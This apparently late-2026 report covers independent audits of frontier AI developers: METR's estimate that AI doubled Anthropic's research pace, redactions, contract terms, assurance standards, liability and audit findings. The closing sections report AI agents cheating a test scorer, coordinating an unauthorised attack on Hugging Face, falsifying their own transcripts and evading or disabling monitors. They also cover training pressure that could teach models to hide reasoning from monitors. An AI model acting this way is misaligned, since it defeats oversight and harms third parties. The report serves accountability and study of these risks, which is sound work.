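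### The estimate of 1.9 times

METR's main public evidence is a line on a graph. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index, the AECI, its version of an index that the research group Epoch publishes. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (rise per year since October 2025) ÷ (rise per year before October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic makes nearly two years of its former progress in one year. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3, presumably because the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in fitting the line and not doubts about what the index measures.

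METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of about two, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be improving at only about 1.2 times its old rate. Staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. This bears out METR's objection in May that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI fully automates research.

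Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers for themselves in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A gap this large can arise when AI speeds up only part of the research process. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the process twelvefold and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, the whole process goes about twice as fast. If the true speed-up for that 55 percent were only fourfold, the process would still go 1.7 times as fast. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate but do little to confirm it.

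METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident in this finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports uncertainty and disagreement within the team on other points, although the team still concluded that the rate of improvement had doubled.

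### What Anthropic had told the public

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the R&D section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

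The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The August report stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that Anthropic didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave a factor of 1.97.

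Anthropic's public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, since the figure was 1.97. But a reader would take it to mean comfortably less than 2, and the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had an interval that extended to 2.8. Anthropic could accurately have said that it was about at the threshold and couldn't tell which side it was on. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the public report, so the finding is one of the clearest examples so far of an auditor correcting a developer's public account.

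After reading the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then acknowledged this in a filing for its stock-market listing, citing its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications. Together, the auditor's report and the filing gave the public a better answer than the August risk report had, and investors can sue if a filing is misleading.

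### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

In response, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't because of the redactions. It wrote that the table and other explanations in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. It said the public therefore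 has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

In 2025, METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. When it later reviewed the February 2026 report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. By November 2026, most of the best evidence was missing from the public version. METR had seen far more sensitive material than before, so there was far more to remove, and the change doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. The public learned more in November than from the earlier reviews, but it could check a smaller share of the evidence METR relied on.

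The embedded team's narrower redaction rules might not have saved much of this evidence, because the study was largely about details of training and computing power, which Anthropic counts among its commercial secrets.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding for the company, defended the redactions as commercially necessary and said they avoided helping rivals go faster. He argued that a faster race would worsen the risks that worry METR. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons. He also said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

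The argument about rivals is strong for some of the evidence. A competitor could use a chart of which training changes had produced the largest gains to decide where to put its engineers, and it would be strange for a company that has just called for a slower race to publish one. The argument is weaker for overall measurements, because a rival would learn little about method from the share of Anthropic's speed-up that is due to AI or from how certain METR is about that share. Findings about bottlenecks fall in between. Evidence that a particular kind of training does not yet show diminishing returns would be useful to anyone deciding what to spend money on.

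The commercial argument explains why Anthropic wants redactions, but not why the public should welcome them. McCandlish offered both arguments for the same cuts, but Anthropic could mark each cut with the reason for it. US government agencies similarly mark the legal ground for each deletion when they release documents under freedom-of-information law.

The published conclusions suggest that Anthropic did not use the redactions to hide bad news, at least on the main points. METR was able to report that progress had doubled, that it had found no clear bottleneck and that Anthropic's own report had understated the acceleration. These findings were inconvenient for a company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown in September. A cynic could reply that investors like to hear about rapid progress shortly before a flotation, and that a headline figure without its evidence makes good advertising.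 This reading is unlikely because METR took no payment and drew its own conclusions, but readers can't rule it out from the redacted report.

Both of McCandlish's arguments are about publication, so they don't justify keeping the complete report within Anthropic and METR. A government institute, or a second auditor under the same confidentiality rules, could read it without giving rivals a roadmap and then tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. More readers would add some risk of leaks, but a report shared with a handful of cleared officials is much easier to control than a public one.

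The case for secrecy should also weaken over time. Methods that give Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, but evidence about how fast AI was improving itself would still be valuable then. An agreement could have each redaction expire on a set date unless the developer renews it and gives a reason.

### What readers can still check

The redactions didn't put everything out of reach. The table sets out what readers have for each of METR's main findings.

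| Finding | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The index is rising 1.9 times as fast | The trend in test scores and other ways of reading it | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up | Its timing, some interview quotations and the staff polls | Most of the reasoning |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | METR's statement of its doubts | The analysis of each bottleneck |
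| Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration | The wording of that report | The private version and the data behind it |

Outsiders have already used the first row. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he read the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

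Ord's figure is just below METR's confidence interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Ord and METR still disagree about whether to treat the larger training run as a one-off. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. To choose between the two readings, an outsider would need to know how much computing power Anthropic used for each model.

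Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models rather than its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he came away convinced.

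Critics could refute METR's public argument without showing that its conclusion was wrong, and more public data wouldn't change that. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR wrote that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR's defenders can't produce the evidence that would settle the matter.

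Many well-informed readers trusted METR anyway. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and said after the report that he had been seriously wrong. Unless he had other sources, his change of mind is evidence of METR's reputation more than of the speed-up. METR's own change of mind is better evidence of the speed-up, because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration and came to believe in one after seeing the private data. That makes it less likely that the researchers found an acceleration because they were looking for one.

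Outsiders cannot assess how well METR weighed evidence that its own staff found ambiguous. Readers also have to trust that the table of redactions is complete, which METR can vouch for. They have to trust too that the few items Anthropic never showed METR would not have changed the result, and METR cannot vouch for that because it didn't see them.

Some of these findings will become easier to check. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, or closely related models, outsiders can run public tests and see whether the scores are consistent with those METR reported. The finding on bottlenecks is effectively a forecast for the year to October 2027. If progress slows sharply before then without a deliberate slowdown, readers will have a reason to doubt the hidden analysis, even if Anthropic never publishes it.

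## Contract terms: minimum conditions, assurance, liability and disputes

Readers of METR's study had to take much of its reasoning on trust. How far that trust is justified depends partly on contract terms that most of them will never see. Besides scope, access, payment and publication, an audit agreement sets out how firm a conclusion the auditor will give, who may rely on it, who bears the loss if it is wrong, and how either side can end the work. Accountants have standard terms for most of this. AI auditors have published their own minimum conditions, but the signed agreements only partly meet them.

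### How much confidence a conclusion expresses

AI auditors could borrow three kinds of engagement from accountants: reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures. The international standard ISAE 3000 defines the first two for work other than checking past financial statements. ISRS 4400 covers the third, in which the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the results without drawing an overall conclusion.

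Suppose a developer states that its monitor reviewed at least 99 percent of its internal agents' sessions from January to June. An auditor could report on that statement in any of these ways.

| Engagement | What the auditor does | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | "In our opinion, the company's statement about its monitor is fairly stated, in all material respects." |
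| Limited assurance | Does less work, but enough for a meaningful conclusion | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out the agreed steps and reports what they showed | "We drew 60 sessions at random from the company's log and found a monitor record for 58. We express no opinion." |

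ISAE 3000 doesn't set a percentage for the acceptable risk, but sample sizes can illustrate the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. By the same arithmetic as for clean model tests, a random sample of about 300 sessions with no misses gives good support for the developer's figure, while a sample of 60 with no misses only makes a miss rate above about 5 percent unlikely. With the smaller sample as the only evidence, an auditor could justify a limited assurance conclusion but not a reasonable assurance one.

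"Nothing has come to our attention" can sound more reassuring than it should, since an auditor who hardly looked could write the same words. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and to explain that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable-assurance report. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for a similar purpose and want every audit report to state its level.

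Agreed-upon procedures work well for readers who know exactly what they want checked. But the client helps choose the steps, ISRS 4400 doesn't itself require the practitioner to be independent, and readers can mistake a page of accurate findings for assurance that nothing is wrong. A company that has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December could buy such a report quickly. It wouldn't really satisfy the White House Accord, which calls for an assessment of whether controls are operating as intended, because that assessment requires a conclusion and an agreed-upon procedures report doesn't give one.

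The AI reports so far most resemble limited assurance. If Apollo Research searches OpenAI's internal records and finds no attempt at subversion, its conclusion will amount to "nothing has come to our attention". METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are similar, because the reviewers start from a company's written claims and look for reasons to doubt them. METR's November study doesn't fit any of the three, because it produced an estimate with a range. For a question like how fast AI research is speeding up, a range is more informative than a verdict on whether a statement is materially wrong.

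The resemblance to limited assurance is loose. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can accept an assurance engagement only if there are suitable criteria to measure the subject against. Ajeya Cotra objects that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. If so, many of those claims could receive neither limited nor reasonable assurance. Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. An accountant asked to report on that risk would probably have to decline the work.

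Accountants must also generally refuse an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion. Nightingale expects Apollo to be in roughly that position at OpenAI. That rule might be wrong for such a new field, because the public would learn more from a report listing what OpenAI withheld than from no report.

Not every outside assessment is meant to provide assurance. According to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, outsiders may help build confidence in a safety claim, add an independent method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Only the first purpose calls for an assurance conclusion, so an agreement should state which purpose the developer is paying or granting access for.

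### What auditors ask for

The open letter of 18 September came from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Its signatories include the head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions: independence, a range of auditors, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. The table compares their main demands with the signed agreements.

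| What the letter asks for | What the signed agreements provide |
|---|---|
| No ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it and no reward that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but Accenture earns money from helping businesses use Claude |
| Several auditors, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with staff | OpenAI has four, but each has a different assignment |
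| Narrow non-disclosure agreements, and redactions only to protect critical interests, under a time limit | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and no time limit is public |
| Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce can take concerns directly to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report | No such protection is public |
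| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-to-one conversations | METR comes close at Anthropic, but OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to |

Transluce, the auditor, acknowledges that its access at OpenAI will not be comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

It is easy to appoint several auditors, but harder to get findings that readers can compare. OpenAI's four auditors are each answering a different question, so they will have little chance to disagree. Anthropic already has three evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If two of them reviewed the same safeguard, readers could see how much the findings depend on the evaluator.

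METR's own terms, published in October, overlap heavily with the letter. According to Reuters, METR wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. METR is stricter than the letter about money, since it takes no payment, while the letter rules out only payments that depend on findings. Under both sets of terms, some information may stay secret, but readers should at least be told where the gaps are.

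Anthropic's agreement with METR meets most of these conditions. OpenAI's pilots come closest to meeting them on disclosure, because Apollo and Transluce could publish many of their terms. The pilots fall furthest short on staff interviews and the breadth of redactions.

### The AEF-1 standard

The letter's signatories offer AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) as an example of how to standardise such conditions. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). An evaluator fills in a checklist and publishes it with the results, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

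The auditors largely wrote the standard themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as its first authors. Stosz works at Transluce and Foster at METR. This is normal for a young profession, and auditors know the practical obstacles better than anybody, but they also have some reason not to write rules they would fail. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve organisations in the forum and describes overlapping boards, staff and funders. One member of METR's board was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

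*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviews the standard's conflict-of-interest rules and finds gaps in nearly all of them. The table lists the main clauses on independence.

| Clause | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control (2.2) | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A rival developer could have such control |
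| Conflicts (2.4) | The evaluator clearly disclosed relevant potential conflicts | No checklist question would catch shares given to a sister |
| Equity (2.4, item 3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | Disclosure doesn't remove the stake, and donors' own holdings can stay hidden |
| Employment (2.4, item 5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers don't count |

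The checklist can leave out relevant employment ties. During METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman takes this from METR's own disclosures, but someone who read only that answer would have missed the job talks. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't include the earlier job.

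The general duty in clause 2.4 is broad enough to cover both cases, but a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or would prefer not to mention. Disclosure rules in other fields cover past interests as well as current ones. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before a paper was submitted. Adding a similar period and a question about job talks to the checklist would take two lines.

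Banning everyone with ties to an AI company would be much harder in such a small field. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers a blanket exclusion both impractical and undesirable. American heart specialists have a workable compromise for their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. Under a similar rule, the evaluator in METR's study who was talking to Anthropic about a job could have explained the data but would have left the conclusions to others.

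Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for not addressing the auditor's hope of being invited back, but no checklist could remove that hope while developers choose their auditors.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether an evaluator has met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence by outward signs because the contracts were confidential. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, which should give readers more information.

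### Disputes and early endings

Transluce has the clearest published route for disputes. It can escalate from its contact person at OpenAI to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise the matter with the committee directly, so the executives can't block a complaint.

The published terms set no deadlines, however, and the pilot lasts only six weeks, or 30 working days. If the contact person, the executives and the committee each took five working days over a request for data, half the pilot would be gone before Transluce had an answer. A simple remedy would be to require a decision within two or three days and to extend the pilot by any time lost waiting for one.

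There is also nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation to decide a dispute. Commercial contracts often name an arbitrator, but arbitration usually takes months. For a short audit, a single expert with security clearance from the developer, accepted by both sides beforehand, could rule on most requests within days.

Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any further access the auditor requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the auditor. They also want the developer to make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the worst cases would go to a government body if all other steps had failed.

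METR's remedy in a dispute with Anthropic is to challenge a redaction publicly. Apollo's head of research likewise complained about OpenAI on social media, though readers could learn little from that exchange. Publicity is fast and free, but it works best for auditors with a reputation and a large audience.

A dispute may lead the auditor to resign or the company to dismiss it. In financial auditing, a company listed in the United States must report either event within four business days and describe any important recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. In the EU, a company can dismiss its statutory auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion about accounting.

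Transluce's published terms don't cover early termination, so a developer might be able to end a pilot when the findings are awkward, and an auditor might be able to withdraw silently. A fixed-length assessment can also cut off an inquiry even when it ends normally, because it stops on the planned date unless the parties extend it. Charnock and colleagues describe an alternative in which the auditor continues until it has completed agreed tests or has enough evidence to answer each question, up to a maximum length. This would remove most of the advantage a developer could gain by answering slowly.

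### Retaliation and safe harbours

A developer that disliked a report could sue the auditor, cut off its access or free computing, or tell other companies that the auditor can't keep secrets. The open letter asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract can protect the auditor fairly well against lawsuits, but it can't force the developer to renew, so funding from other sources matters more for that risk.

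The letter's protection covers auditors but not the employees who talk to them. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI suggest that employees need it more. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues even worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An audit agreement could include a promise not to penalise staff for answering an auditor's questions in good faith, which would be almost no burden for an honest developer. The developer could send that clause to every employee on the first day.

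A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Security researchers already have similar protection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to sue over it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this protection to AI and adding a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop also called for legal protection.

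A safe harbour can be useful even for embedded auditors, whom the developer has invited in. Their work can involve attacking a monitor or trying to break out of a restricted environment, and an unexpected finding may tempt them to go beyond what the agreement covers. If they are unsure of its limits, they will probably stop well short of them. Charnock and colleagues expect a safe harbour to reduce this caution. It would also give auditors a reason to follow the agreed methods, because they would lose its protection if they ignored them.

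A developer can promise not to sue an auditor, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2019, two security testers broke into an Iowa courthouse at night under a contract with the state's court administration, and the county sheriff arrested them anyway. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. An AI auditor faces a similar danger if an agent escapes during a test and attacks another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A law could give auditors broader protection than a developer's promise. Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practice.

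Developers worry that anything they show an auditor may end up in court. Showing incident reports or board minutes to an outsider can open them to compelled disclosure, and California is already suing OpenAI over alleged incidents of the kind that auditors study. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an auditor who receives a legal demand should warn the developer where the law allows, and that either of them could ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also suggest that the agreement preserve any legal right to blow the whistle, so that confidentiality terms can't stop someone from reporting serious wrongdoing they have found.

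### Who may rely on a report, and who pays if it is wrong

Courts have usually limited who can sue a careless auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover for negligence from accountants who had approved a failing company's books. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American states now also allow claims from a limited group who the auditor knew would use the report. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditor owes a duty to its shareholders as a body, but not to individuals deciding whether to buy shares. British audit reports now commonly include a paragraph disclaiming responsibility to anyone else.

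AI auditors write for third parties, to whom accountants disclaim liability. METR says its approach to working with companies is meant for projects "that the public might rely on to understand risks". The public is the right audience for such reports, but relying on a report doesn't give a reader a legal claim. If an auditor negligently declared a monitor sound and an AI agent then got past it and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would probably struggle to recover damages from the auditor under the traditional rules.

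Making auditors fully liable to everyone would be worse. A catastrophe could cost billions, far more than METR raises in a year. No nonprofit could afford to insure that risk, and sensible people would stop auditing the most dangerous systems.

Some countries limit financial auditors' liability. German law caps it at €16 million for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company, but sets no cap for gross negligence or intent. In Britain, a company can agree a limit with its auditor for one financial year at a time if shareholders approve, but a court can override a limit that isn't fair and reasonable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is stricter and considers that an auditor loses its independence if the client agrees to cover the cost of the auditor's own negligence.

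The American rule matters for AI because a developer could offer such an indemnity as part of a generous safe harbour. Protecting an auditor who attacks a monitor in good faith encourages thorough work, but extending that protection to an auditor who never ran the tests it describes discourages it. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this kind of liability gap. An agreement can do so by covering lawsuits over authorised testing and unwelcome findings while leaving the auditor liable for careless or false statements.

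The current AI agreements have no publicly known liability cap, indemnity or insurance requirement. Transluce lists who pays for computing and who approves its staff, but not what either side would owe the other after a mistake. Service contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid, which would be zero for an auditor that takes no fee. An auditor could publish its liability terms without revealing anything about a model, and readers would then know whether it risked anything besides its reputation.

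## What audits have found, and what developers did

Auditors of frontier AI have short track records. METR, sometimes with Redwood Research, did most of the completed work inside developers that has been publicly described in detail. SecureBio's pilot review at Anthropic had produced no public findings by early December 2026.

### The Frontier Risk Report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment". METR defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The process went as follows:

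1. Each company opened its internal models and private information to METR, including raw chains of thought and trends in its pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval.

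METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence that METR organised under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

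On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

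METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits part of this assessment. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to cheat, and they organised for days without OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI had launched them for a test, so the incident is weak evidence about how well agents could resist a shutdown. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot, and METR had published its warning about seven weeks earlier. The warning was general, though, and didn't identify the system the agents would misuse.

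### Silent withdrawal

The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public.

If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public report would have covered only the four companies with less to hide. Readers would have taken it as representative of the industry. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. METR could prevent the problem next time by naming the participants at the start.

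METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore know that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company's was worst, so that company faces no more public pressure than the others.

METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is reasonable. More worryingly, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR mentioned only the removals that were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

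### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked with them as a contractor. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and worked on its premises at the end of July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August.

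On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 280 transcripts of agents' runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They worried that the selection was incomplete. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those.

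OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, from a simpler, broader search. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

This was good auditing, because a test that took little effort showed the evidence was incomplete and produced a figure the company could check. The investigators were also lucky that OpenAI agreed to continue. If the work had ended after the planned two days, they would have had to rely on less than a third of the relevant activity. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

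Their main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents wanted to trick the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. They feared that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI wasn't running that check.
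- Agents had falsified some of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases that the investigators found were small experiments.
- A search for agents that thought of alerting a human found between three and six. None of them did it.

The account also describes an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system. In response, OpenAI started a security investigation. It paused some tests, addressed a vulnerability, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents were using the new copy to communicate, so the repair had not stopped the behaviour.

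### What the investigators couldn't examine or publish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation had been, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. The scope also excluded this delay, which is probably what outsiders would most want independently explained.

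OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment informed its own analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. The investigators weren't asked how the behaviour arose in training either, so the report covers what the agents did almost hour by hour but explains very little about why this model behaved that way.

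The investigators' reliance on AI agents caused another problem. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that company's system process OpenAI's secrets.

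Anthropic promised broader access when it hired METR in September to investigate Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks. As of 5 November, about when it would have ended, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents.

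### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft that assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low.

Its most important effect came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions, including that training had not penalised the models for writing down suspicious reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss it.

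Anthropic first answered that the pressure in training had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them privately, but METR had done only one interview when it wrote the review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence.

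The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR its draft sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections: that the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic's main evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

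METR shared its review with Anthropic on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones because of the revision. It published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can't have that evidence before release, and its reliability depends on how thorough the search for incidents was. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to company systems during a test in January. Anthropic had missed the relevant sessions when it first searched its records and found them only in August.

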